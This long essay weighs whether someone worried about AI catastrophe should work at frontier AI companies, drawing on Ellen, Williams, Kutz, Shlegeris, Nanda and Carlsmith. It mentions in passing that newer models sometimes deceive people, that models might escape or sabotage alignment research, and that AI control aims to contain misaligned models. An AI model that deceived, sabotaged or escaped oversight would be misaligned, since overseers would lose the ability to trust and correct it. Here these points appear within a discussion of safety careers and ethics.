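Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that good safety researchers can do harm by working at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A respected safety team helps such a company recruit idealistic engineers, reassure customers and persuade politicians that strict rules are unnecessary. Ellen would rather the companies hired less talented people who looked less trustworthy.

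He also thinks safety researchers cannot catch up while other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. And a company under pressure from competitors can move safety researchers to other work. His example is a rumour that Google had moved some of DeepMind's safety researchers onto its Gemini models for part of their time. He admitted he could not confirm the rumour, so it adds little to the argument.

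Ellen aimed much of his criticism at 80,000 Hours, which listed jobs at these companies as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Some of the jobs, such as IT support at OpenAI, had no obvious connection to safety. Another commenter described a halo effect, in which a charity known for caring about doing good passes some of its reputation to any company it recommends. Staff at 80,000 Hours disagreed that safety research at these companies does net harm, but they removed a prompt-engineering job at Anthropic from the list. In May 2024, 80,000 Hours updated its general advice to say that the previous year's events had made it more worried about these companies, but that it still thought some people should work for them.

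A commenter who disagreed with Ellen argued that the company would fill the job anyway, probably with someone less skilled and less worried, and would keep advertising its concern for safety only slightly less convincingly. He added that the beliefs of people who work together tend to converge, so the staff will take the idea that AI could kill everyone less seriously if none of them argues for it. He would even recommend capabilities roles, because the fears of an engineer who builds the models are harder to dismiss than those of a safety specialist, which colleagues can put down to her job.

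How much that matters depends on who would fill the vacancy and what the engineer could do with her influence. Ellen said he would be more hopeful about insiders if some of them exposed what their employers were doing. His critic answered that current models were not yet dangerous enough and that there was nothing to expose, since everyone knew the companies were trying to build AGI. Ellen thought it would be too late to act by the time the danger was obvious.

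### George the chemist

If the engineer could show that she would do more good than harm, she would have answered most of Rogero, Elmore and Ellen's arguments. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an extract from a 1973 book, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man for whom doing more good than harm might not be enough.

George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he is opposed to chemical warfare. The older man replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

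According to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably advance more slowly. Williams was struck that utilitarians find this answer *obvious*. They hold George as responsible for what the other chemist would do in his place as for his own actions. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, calls this doctrine by its usual name, *negative responsibility*.

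Williams thought that people are specially responsible for their own actions, because those actions come from their own projects and convictions. He used *integrity* to mean, roughly, the unity between a person's commitments and her actions. A utilitarian George would have to drop his opposition to chemical weapons whenever somebody else's plans changed which choice had the best consequences, and Williams doubted that anyone could treat a conviction at the centre of his life as something to give up so easily.

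Williams did not think that a person's convictions should always outweigh the consequences. In a companion case, an army captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but he objected to a way of thinking that would give Jim no reason to hesitate.

Williams considered two ways a utilitarian might defend George's refusal by counting more of its effects. The first counts the guilt George would feel in the job, but a utilitarian who thinks he should take it must regard the guilt as irrational and give it little weight. The second counts the example George would set, but hardly anyone would hear about it. The AI case differs on the second point, because when a well-known safety researcher joins Anthropic, many people in her field find out, and some will take it as a sign that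 the job is respectable. Ellen's worry about lending a company a good name is therefore a utilitarian reason for refusing that George did not have.

The engineer's objection may also differ from George's. He opposes the weapons themselves, whereas she may think that powerful AI would be good if people built it slowly and carefully. She would then be acting on her convictions by researching how to build it carefully. If she thinks, as Rogero does, that nobody should be building it yet, her position is much closer to George's.

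### Is it self-indulgent to refuse?

George's refusal may protect his conscience but harm other people, since his family stays poor and someone worse gets the job. Critics call this moral self-indulgence or, in a phrase Williams took from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, a "possessive attitude" towards one's own virtue.

In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams agreed that this is a real fault but argued that it is a fault of motive. One generous man thinks about the person who needs help, while another thinks about how generous he is being, and only the second is self-indulgent. By this standard, George is self-indulgent if he cares more about having nothing to do with chemical weapons than about what they do to people. He may say "not through me", but we can't tell from those words which he cares about more, because people who say them may be afraid of contamination,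 too proud to be coerced, or simply hate what they are being asked to do.

On this account, a person shows integrity by acting on what she cares about most deeply, and integrity is not itself a motive. If she refuses a job *in order to* preserve her integrity, she is thinking about herself.

Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too. Williams imagined a man who, for the sake of the general good, abandons someone who depends on him, but who is mainly attached to a picture of himself as benevolent. The engineer might likewise be self-indulgent in accepting the job if she is attracted by the thought of being the person who saved the world. Elmore suspects many safety employees of something close to this.

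Williams admitted that motives are hard to judge, even one's own. He gave some weight to whether a person loses something by acting as she does. An engineer who turns down shares that could be worth millions has better evidence of her sincerity than one who accepts them, although refusing also earns respect among people who agree with Elmore.

The accusation also assumes that refusing makes things worse. Williams granted this for the sake of argument by considering only what he called *reliable* choices, in which it is beyond reasonable doubt that refusing will lead to the worse outcome. He had little patience with philosophers who avoid hard cases by insisting that such choices never occur. But the engineer's choice is not one of them, because nobody can tell her beyond reasonable doubt that the company will be more dangerous without her. It is therefore far from clear that keeping her conscience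 clear would harm anyone else.

### Taking part in what others do

If George took the job, he would also be helping others make chemical weapons, which raises the question of complicity. Many people assume they are answerable only for harm they made a difference to and could control. Christopher Kutz rejects this assumption in his book *Complicity*, using the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War as one example. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a commentary on the book, puts the dead at 35,000 and supposes that no individual airman affected the number. An airman who concluded that he need not care what happened would still seem morally defective. Kutz holds that the airman is accountable for what the group did because he intentionally took part, "independently of the actual difference" he made.

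For Kutz, taking part means acting with the intention of doing one's share of something people do together. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, illustrates this with Kutz's example of a picnic. One friend buys the wine and another buys the cheese. Neither purchase is a picnic, but both friends were buying for the picnic, so each can say "we did it".

Employees often reply that their job is too narrow to make them complicit. Kutz imagines Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings at a university laboratory. The US Defense Department pays for her research, which will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. He also describes an engineer who has reason to believe that his company puts his control modules into land mines as well as consumer goods. The engineer is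 complicit if he keeps working there, however sceptical he is about the company's aims.

Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension between what they do and how they describe it. She would ask whether an employee's account of her job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation that defines the job. Lawson (2013) extends Kutz's principle in another direction and argues that people are to blame for collective harms they *knowingly* take part in.

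Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, set a stricter condition. For them, a person is complicit only if she contributes to someone else's wrong in a way that causes it or could cause it. They also measure how complicit she is. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, they calculate blame as follows:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

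Responsibility depends on whether a person acts voluntarily and knows she is contributing to something wrong. How much she contributes depends partly on how essential her part is, how close it is to the harm and whether anyone can reverse it. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no responsibility or blame for it.

To apply this to an AI company, suppose that its project is wrong and that the badness of the wrong is 1. The other figures below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented only to show how the formula works.

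| Employee | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Safety researcher who wants the company to win the race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Safety researcher who wants the company to slow down | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Cook in the staff canteen | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 |

The two safety researchers could do identical work, yet one bears more than twice as much blame because she shares the company's aims. The cook bears almost none because he may know little about the models, his meals would contribute only remotely to any catastrophe, and the company could replace him in a week.

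Kutz's principle also condemns the capabilities researcher, but it is harsher on the others. The safety researcher resembles Miriam. If the company needs her tests before it can release a model, she is helping to release it even if she works only on safety. She would have a better defence if her job were to find reasons against a release and the company really would cancel one on her advice. The cook is implicated too, because the canteen exists to keep the researchers fed and at work, and he deals with the company every day, as the land-mine engineer does. It seems excessive to hold a cook accountable for the end of the world, so Kutz's principle alone is a poor guide to who should refuse a job. It is more plausible as an account of what people owe afterwards. The commentary on Kutz mentions regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and a cook could reasonably reflect on having fed the researchers.

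Complicity does not settle whether the engineer should refuse, either. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. They have in mind aid workers who may have to supply a warlord to feed starving people. The engineer could reason the same way about a safety role, so long as she admits that she is contributing to something wrong and doesn't claim that her good intentions keep her from being complicit.

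### Imposing a risk

Unlike George's laboratory, which studies ways of killing people, an AI developer does not intend to kill anyone and may never do so. If the only possible wrong is the catastrophe itself, then by the engineer's own estimate there is a 90% chance that nobody at the company is complicit in anything, and no one can know until it is too late. But most people think that a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he endangered. If they are right, the company may already be doing wrong by exposing people to the risk, and its staff contribute to that wrong whether or not a disaster follows. Lepora and Goodin's definition of complicity allows for this, because it includes contributions that only *could* cause harm, such as a back-up assassin's when the first assassin doesn't miss.

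Sober drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, yet few people think driving is wrong. The risk to each pedestrian is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, the law limits how people may drive, and insurers compensate the injured. Frontier AI might also benefit nearly everyone if it cured many diseases. It does worse on the other three points, since some of the people building it think the risk is large and nobody could compensate the victims if humanity went extinct.

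Consent is hard to apply as a condition, because if a project needed the agreement of everyone it endangered, any one of eight billion people could veto almost any new technology. The case for refusing needs a weaker condition, perhaps approval by governments that answer to the people at risk. An engineer who accepted that condition would be objecting to who made the decision, so she might refuse the job today and take it once her country's legislature had licensed the project, even if the project had become no safer.

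The engineer's future manager puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, but that low estimate isn't enough to dismiss the objection. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million at her estimate of 10%. He still needs to show that the benefits justify the risk, and perhaps they do. But no one has asked people whether they would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk in exchange for a cure for cancer, though perhaps most would.

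The two also differ in how much blame they would bear for the same work. Responsibility depends on knowing that a thing is wrong, so the worried engineer would be more to blame than the unworried manager. On that test alone, people could escape blame by not looking into the danger. The summary of Lepora and Goodin's book prevents this by also counting what a person *should* have known. The manager's low estimate therefore excuses him only if he reached it with some care, which again raises the question of how well people inside a project can judge its danger.

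The companies can also reply that rivals would impose the risk anyway. Suppose the world faces a 10% chance of catastrophe if a careful company stays out of the race and 9% if it joins. Then the company makes everyone slightly safer by joining, and it is strange to say that this wrongs them. Kutz could answer that the company still takes part in endangering them, just as George would still be making weapons if he made them slowly. But if the figures were right, the objection about consent would lose much of its force, because most people would presumably have agreed to the lower risk. The weak point in the reply is the 9% estimate, because the people most confident that a company lowers the risk tend to work there.

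### If every worried person refused

When a reader suggested that someone else would take the job, Ellen answered that it is a mistake to treat refusal only as an individual decision. One person's refusal, like a protest with one marcher, achieves little. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project on his own, and it carried on without him. It is unclear whether an AI project would slow down if everyone who feared it refused to work on it, or whether it would only lose its worried staff.

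Refusal would slow a project substantially only if the worried researchers are hard to replace. If 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers are worried and all of them leave, work that would have taken a year takes about 17 months, assuming that none can be replaced and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. If the company replaces all 300 with people who are 20% less productive, the work takes about three weeks longer than a year, and no worried researchers remain.

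It also assumes that many of them hold capabilities roles. If most work in safety, their departure would remove a lot of testing and argument but little of the work that makes models more powerful. Worried people could all refuse capabilities roles without leaving any safety team short of staff, so collectively refusing those roles is much easier to defend than refusing every job. Ellen would reply that a company without its safety team would lose its reputation, and then its recruits and its allies in government. That assumes engineers, customers and politicians would notice the team had gone and care.

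People would also have to refuse to work for the other developers, since by Rogero's own account the most reckless company sets the pace. They would have to do so soon, because as AI models take over more of the research, a company loses less when people refuse to work for it.

Jason asked Elmore what would happen if effective altruists left the companies en masse. She expected almost nothing to change there, because she thought they weren't making the companies safer anyway, but she hoped the movement outside would become clearer and more outspoken. Another commenter was surprised that the companies would pay such high salaries to people who weren't helping them. Someone replied on Elmore's behalf that these employees might be helping to build profitable products without making them safer. That is a good answer, but it suggests that the companies would lose something after all if these employees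 left. Elmore's hopes for the movement also assume that people speak more freely once they have nothing to lose, and that governments would listen to them.

None of this gives the engineer much reason to refuse by herself, because if the others don't join her, the company merely loses one more worried person. The argument has more force for people whose decisions others follow, such as a famous researcher or a careers charity that advises thousands, which is partly why Ellen addressed his complaints to 80,000 Hours. Ordinary employees could sign a pledge to leave that takes effect only when, say, 500 colleagues have signed it, so that nobody gives up a job for nothing. The letter that employees signed in July 2026 shows that they can organise in large numbers, although resigning is a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter.

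## The case for joining to reduce the risk from inside

Many people who fear AI as much as the engineer does would tell her to take the job. They expect somebody to build very powerful AI soon whether or not she helps, and they think only people inside the companies can take some of the steps that would make it safer. Several of those who argue this in public work for the companies, so their assurances deserve less weight than the reasons they give.

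### What an insider can do

As a safety researcher, the engineer could study new models before their release, probably with more computing power than she would have elsewhere. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz argued that early access matters because bad behaviour can appear suddenly from one generation of models to the next. He said that earlier models hardly ever deceived people, but later ones sometimes do, although nobody trained them to. The best model freely available to outsiders may not yet have the problem.

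His guest was Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who added that company staff can build a finding into the product. A good idea has little effect unless someone implements it. Todd thought some important research happens outside the companies, and mentioned Redwood Research, an independent group that helped pioneer AI control (ways of limiting the damage a model could do even if it is badly aligned). Anthropic's Claude was one of the episode's sponsors.

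Rogero complained that safety research at these companies makes their products better. Neel Nanda, who leads a safety team at Google DeepMind, agrees that it often does but doesn't see this as an objection. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that safety researchers want models to do what people intend, which is also what customers want. He would ask whether the work advances safety more than general capabilities. Wiblin suggested that the company would then fund the work anyway. Nanda replied that it would do so late and in a hurry. The standard way to fix a fault is to train the model on more corrective data, which he thinks would fail against a model that deceives people. He wants his team to have better methods ready before anyone urgently needs them.

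The engineer could also work in security. Outsiders can study some models, but they can't guard the weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. A security engineer does comparatively little to make the next model more powerful, so her job is also among the easiest to justify.

Other staff write the rules for releasing a model and check whether the model meets them. Good rules may spread to competitors. Anthropic published its "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and 80,000 Hours thinks this policy influenced the similar ones that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted over the following year. But these policies are voluntary, and a company can weaken its own rules.

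Insiders can also produce evidence of danger that outsiders will believe. A company that demonstrates a danger in its own model is more credible than a campaigner, who may be guessing, because the company knows the model and is testifying against its own interest. But this only works if the company allows the evidence to be published. A careless company might forbid that or stop staff from looking for evidence, so the method may work worst at the companies the public most needs to be warned about.

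Nanda now thinks a safety team has more to do inside a company than he once assumed. He had expected the company to have already taken every step that made it money and to block the rest. Financial markets are full of people whose job is to find opportunities that others have missed, but large companies generally employ nobody to do this for safety. Many useful measures have no opponents but still won't happen unless the safety team carries them out. Important decisions pass through several layers of busy managers, who rely on advisers, so a person whose technical judgement they respect can influence those decisions without much formal power.

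But only a few senior people have that kind of influence. According to Nanda, most people who improve safety at DeepMind do so by giving these senior people evidence that a method works, or finished code, which managers accept much more readily than a proposal. A new engineer can expect to spend her time on this work and to seldom be present when decisions are made. Nanda has an interest in believing that his own team matters, but his explanation of how it matters is specific enough for other employees to dispute.

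### Ten people at a careless company

All this seems to require a company that is willing to listen, but Buck Shlegeris (2025) argues in *Ten people on the inside* that a few worried staff would matter even at a company that won't. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which has collaborated with Anthropic. He imagines a rushing company that pays lip service to AI risk but doesn't take the danger of misaligned models seriously, although ten of its employees do.

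He thinks "ten is much better than zero" because these ten could substantially reduce the danger by doing, on a small scale, what a responsible company would do. They would gather concrete evidence of risk, add safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape or cause other serious harm, and do alignment research. They would have very little authority. The company would tolerate them only while leaving them alone was easier than firing them, so their measures would have to use few resources and stay out of colleagues' way.

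The argument assumes that safety work has diminishing returns. In an invented example, a company's first ten safety staff lower the chance that its models cause a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, because they take the easiest and most valuable steps. The next 290 lower it from 8% to 5%. Each of the first ten lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, about twenty times as much as each of the others. Someone who wants to reduce the risk might therefore prefer to join a careless company with few safety staff over a careful one that already has many.

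Shlegeris also wants outsiders to do research that the ten could bring in and use. He suggests that if a careless company led the race, more responsible companies that had fallen behind should perhaps prioritise this research over making their own models safer.

Some readers thought he had overestimated how much the ten could do. He sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. One critic estimated perhaps 0.3%, because the ten would be 1% of the research staff if there were a thousand researchers, and a careless company would value their work less than other people's. The critic thought they could still do useful work with so little, but objected mainly that almost every useful safety measure, except some kinds of monitoring, makes somebody else's work harder, if only because the safety team has to keep asking for information. A defender of the essay accepted that some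 of the ten would need a political skill that is unusual among safety researchers.

Others worried that the company might keep information from the ten worried employees, stop hiring people like them, or move its most dangerous project to a small trusted group. These are good reasons to expect less from the ten than Shlegeris does, but they don't show that having them there would be no better than having none.

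His argument is much weaker for Anthropic. One reply to the essay points out that many people there would already try to introduce reasonable safeguards, so one more adds far less. By this reasoning, the engineer should look for a company with hardly anyone like her, but she might not last there. Todd says that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to leave within a couple of years, and gives OpenAI's safety staff as an example.

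Nanda would send to such a company only people who have experience of getting things done in an organisation, can work calmly with colleagues they disagree with about important things, and are good at keeping their own opinions when nobody around them shares them. He finds the last of these hard himself, and thinks that anyone who is no better at it than he is should probably not go. If he and Todd are right, very few people could do the job for long at the companies where one more safety researcher would matter most.

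### Carlsmith's reasons

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith chose to join Anthropic, which has many safety staff. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why, though someone refusing the job could have made many of the same points. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, working mostly on the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the funder, joined Anthropic the same year.

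Carlsmith gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology these companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this. He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

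Carlsmith also doesn't think that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the best plan he could find, which is to "get lucky, or to get the AIs to solve the problem for us". Getting lucky would mean that people could align a superintelligence without major scientific advances. Otherwise, they would have to rely on weaker AIs to make those advances very quickly. People would struggle to check the AIs' work, some of the AIs might be sabotaging it, and nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. Carlsmith thinks this plan is more promising than some of its critics do, but nowhere near good enough.

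He denies that the benefits of superintelligence, such as better medicine, currently justify the risk of building it. The only kind of justification he accepts is that somebody else will build it otherwise. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to try at present, and he supports efforts to bring about such restraint.

Carlsmith does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down by itself. The race resembles a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none raced. Some philosophers think that a person in such a dilemma should act as she would want everyone who reasons like her to act, since their choices will tend to match hers. Carlsmith takes this idea seriously but notes that some companies appear determined to race whatever anyone else does, and so would not stop if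 Anthropic did. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out anyway, but he isn't confident that it would. The essay does not say what conditions would make dropping out a good idea, a question that a reader, Michael Dickens, raised.

Carlsmith's job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He acknowledges that an AI that takes over the world will probably be disobeying its instructions, so better instructions may not help. He replies that instructions can also go wrong when a model obeys them, as King Midas's wish did, and that they affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thought he was unusually well suited to the work and would learn a great deal from it, though he wasn't confident that it was the best thing he could do.

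### Is Anthropic harmful on balance?

Carlsmith considers seven worries about people like him joining AI companies. The most basic is that Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race and building dangerous systems. He thinks it probably does more good than harm, but is "less sure than I'd like to be". A frontier developer can do alignment research on the best models and share the results, show the public how its models misbehave, set standards for the industry, and support regulation or a pause. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things.

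Karnofsky makes a similar argument in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He says that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to a competitive frontier company, and that critics who accuse Anthropic of feeding the race seriously misunderstand the situation. He is married to Anthropic's president and so has a large financial stake in the company, which means his confidence should be treated with the same caution as any other insider's.

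Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good at a crippling commercial cost. This excludes much of his own case for joining, because supporting a long pause, or giving most of the company's computing power to alignment research at the critical moment, would probably be very expensive. The remaining benefits are mainly research, demonstrations and industry standards, and it is much less obvious that these outweigh the harm of a faster race.

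Anthropic's record doesn't settle the matter. Some early investors apparently believed it had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it has since advanced it. Carlsmith says breaking such a promise would be bad, but he thinks the company was sincerely reluctant and at first held back at some sacrifice to itself. Critics accuse it of quietly weakening its scaling policy, for instance by no longer requiring protection against theft by employees with access to the weights. Carlsmith says he hasn't studied this in detail and thinks the changes might be reasonable. He calls Anthropic's former use of secret non-disparagement agreements bad.

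He also imagined the AI industry without Anthropic and felt worse about it. This is a weak test, as he partly admits, because the result depends on what he assumes the company's staff would be doing instead. If half of them worked for governments or independent research groups, the company's absence might look quite attractive.

### A good job in a harmful organisation

Carlsmith thinks that much depends on this worry, but not everything, because a person can do good at a company that does harm. As a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so if the company is harmful, she should expect to be harmful too. But her own job may be an exception. Suppose that an ordinary employee of a harmful company adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A security engineer might add as much by helping the company run smoothly, but remove 0.003 points by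 preventing thefts. Overall, she would lower the risk by 0.002 points.

In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that such a calculation may not settle the question. Taking part might still be wrong, as it might be for George the chemist. An idea he considered when he asked whether Anthropic should stop may also apply here. If many people reason as the engineer does, perhaps she should ask what would happen if they all made the same choice.

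Suppose 200 safety researchers are weighing the same arguments about joining a company. Each one's work would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, for a total of 0.2 points across all 200. But if they all joined, the company would become respectable enough to raise much more money and race faster, which would add 0.5 points. The company would still have its good reputation without any one of them, but all of them joining would raise the risk by 0.3 points overall.

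Carlsmith leaves these questions open, but says he has a reasonably strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, even when he takes duty and correlated choices into account. His examples include Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who both work on safety at Anthropic. He argues that if this intuition is reliable, showing that a company does net harm isn't enough to show that nobody should work there.

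An intuition about people he admired and was about to join isn't strong evidence. He also can't use the answer he gave on Anthropic's behalf. Reckless companies may ignore what Anthropic does, but worried researchers who read the same essays and weigh the same arguments are likely to make the same choice as him. He could reply that if they all adopted the rule "join only for a safety role that you would do much better than the next candidate", a few of them would join the companies and the rest would stay out.

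### What else joining might cost

Some opponents think that worried people should work on capability restraint, and that they can do this better from outside because the companies have strong reasons to resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but most plans for a pause are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He adds that companies can make restraint more likely by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. This is reasonable, though it again relies on a company acting against its commercial interest.

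Carlsmith has less to say against the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. They may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise the company, and leave other organisations short of talent. If Anthropic went wrong, a large part of the field would go wrong with it. Carlsmith replies that his particular work is best done there and that it helps to have colleagues with similar interests. Beyond that, he says he is "biting the bullet". An engineer with more ordinary skills could not say that their particular work is best done at Anthropic.

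Carlsmith negotiated terms to protect his freedom to speak before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He admits that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time could still make him say less, and he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. These terms are generous, and Carlsmith was already a well-known writer when he got them. Before she accepts, the engineer should find out whether the company would offer her something similar.

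Working at Anthropic might also change what he believes. He had published his main views before he joined, so outsiders can check for changes by comparing them with what he writes later. He also planned to stay in touch with people who hold different views. He refused to promise that he would never move towards his colleagues' opinions, because his colleagues might sometimes be right.

On money, he similarly intended to live so that he would be comfortable if he resigned or if Anthropic's shares lost their value. He already owned shares in other companies that would gain from AI, but noted that someone who influences safety decisions at an AI company can affect the value of its shares much more directly.

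Finally, people may take his move as a sign that Anthropic is trustworthy. He says they would be partly right, since he would feel less comfortable at some of its competitors. But he is much more worried about misalignment than he thinks most of its staff are, and he might push harder for regulation. He wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement was, and said he would feel no duty to defend the company or to criticise it publicly whenever he disagreed. The essay can correct the impression only among people who read it. Many more will hear that someone well known for worrying about AI has joined Anthropic, which is the kind of reassurance Ellen feared.

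### Do his premises argue for staying out?

Greg Colbourn, who wants an international treaty to rein in the AI companies, commented that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He copied out its gloomiest passages and accused Carlsmith of "tying himself in knots" to justify a job he knew, deep down, was unconscionable. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who said he had no personal stake in the question, thought Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections and the replies were.

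Chappell is right that the position is consistent. A doctor can think that a war is unjust and badly planned, and still join the army's medical corps. Similarly, someone can believe that nobody should be building superintelligence yet and that, since companies are building it, some worried people should work for them. To show that Carlsmith had contradicted himself, Colbourn would need a further premise, perhaps that safety staff do little except advance the company's project.

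Todd thinks that disagreements about these jobs come mostly from different estimates of the risk. People who consider catastrophe very likely and alignment research hopeless see an indefinite pause as the only solution, and think that company jobs do nothing to bring it about. People who expect humanity to avoid catastrophe, but want better odds, are much keener on working at the companies. Carlsmith doesn't fit neatly into either group, because he finds the present plans inadequate but thinks research could improve them. This second belief matters more to his decision than his exact double-digit estimate of the risk.

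Colbourn has a better point about alternatives. He thinks Carlsmith could have had a large effect as a lobbyist, a diplomat or a public advocate for a treaty. Carlsmith says much of his own uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and that he won't explain his thinking on this. He answers the general objections at length without sharing the comparison that may matter most. He may have good personal reasons for that, but it makes his essay a poor guide for someone with different alternatives.

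Another reader posted an AI-written review of the essay, which praised Carlsmith's openness but said he had paid too little attention to the possibility that many worried researchers will rationalise their way to the same conclusion. Todd has a similar concern. He calls it "a very convenient place to be in" when people decide that their most important contribution is to work for a famous, high-paying and fast-growing company, and advises them to question their motives.

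Suppose 100 worried researchers receive offers, and joining is the best choice for 20 of them. If 18 of those 20 join, but so do 40 of the 80 who should refuse, then only 18 of the 58 who join, about 31%, are right. All 58 may have thought hard about the decision, and all could have written an essay like Carlsmith's. Careful reasons are therefore weak evidence in favour of joining if people can produce them equally well when joining is wrong, though this doesn't show that Carlsmith is one of the 40.

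The engineer can test herself by asking what would have persuaded her to refuse. If she would have accepted the offer whatever she had found out about the company, her research gives her no evidence about whether to join. Todd also asks for a concrete strategy, including a reason she has to carry it out at that company. A plan to test unreleased models for a kind of deception that older models don't show is specific enough to rule out most jobs there, while "I want to help with safety" would fit almost any of them.

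### Which jobs, and for whom

80,000 Hours gives more practical advice than Carlsmith, because it looks at particular jobs. It recommends considering technical safety research, security, work on release policies and some research and advocacy on how to govern AI. It warns against most other jobs, with some exceptions, such as an operations job helping a safety team work with the rest of the company. It also warns that governance staff have a conflict of interest, because they help shape the laws that will bind their own employer.

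Some applicants hope to change a company by arguing for caution while doing an ordinary job. 80,000 Hours thinks that influencing the culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a role, though it can be a bonus for someone who does good in another way. Arguing badly can leave colleagues less convinced than before, and they listen more to someone who is excellent at her job. Nanda saw something similar at DeepMind, where safety staff mostly gain influence by supplying something managers can use. This counts against taking a capabilities role to spread concern informally among colleagues.

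The charity also says that applicants should understand the risks very well, question their own work, follow strict security rules and care less than most people about money and approval. But applicants have to judge most of these qualities in themselves. Todd recommends having close friends who are willing to tell an applicant when she is fooling herself, since most friends prefer to be agreeable.

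80,000 Hours compared the companies in the summer of 2024, and its comparison is now badly out of date. It relied partly on the website AI Lab Watch, which scored Anthropic highest for avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. In May 2026 Todd advised people to look at particular decisions and ask whether a company had kept its commitments when that meant giving something up, because he thought too many applicants went by a company's "good vibes". He didn't offer a new ranking.

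Later in 2026, the charity took a more urgent tone with people already working at frontier companies. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Of its three examples from OpenAI, one is about current employees who raised objections, and the other two are about people who used their experience after leaving. The page therefore also supports taking a job for its career capital and then moving on.

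80,000 Hours recommends that anyone who joins have savings, outside friends and a readiness to quit. A researcher might also arrange to work part of the time with an independent safety group. She should watch for changes in her role, because a safety job can gradually turn into something else, and save her objections for the most important issues.

Like Jason, who commented on Elmore's essay, Todd wants people to decide beforehand how they would respond to particular events, and he suggests they promise it to friends in writing. Such promises are useful because the engineer would make them before the job could affect her judgement. Suppose she writes that she will resign if the company releases a model that has failed one of its own safety tests. Four years later, she may easily believe that the test was too strict. But she will already have decided that such a failure matters, and a friend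 with a copy of the promise can ask her why she hasn't resigned.

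## How much harm and good one employee adds

The older chemist told George that someone else would take the job if he refused, and one of Ellen's critics said much the same about jobs at AI companies. If they are right, the engineer's choice matters less than she thinks. *Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she did not. The EA Forum gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have done her job, so her choice saved fewer than 100 lives. By the same reasoning, a weapons scientist's choice of career may add less harm than her work causes.

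### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a scientist about to start work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to research them, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, since somebody else is always willing to take the job. Most people would dismiss the killer's excuse, but Glover thought it hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges actions by their consequences.

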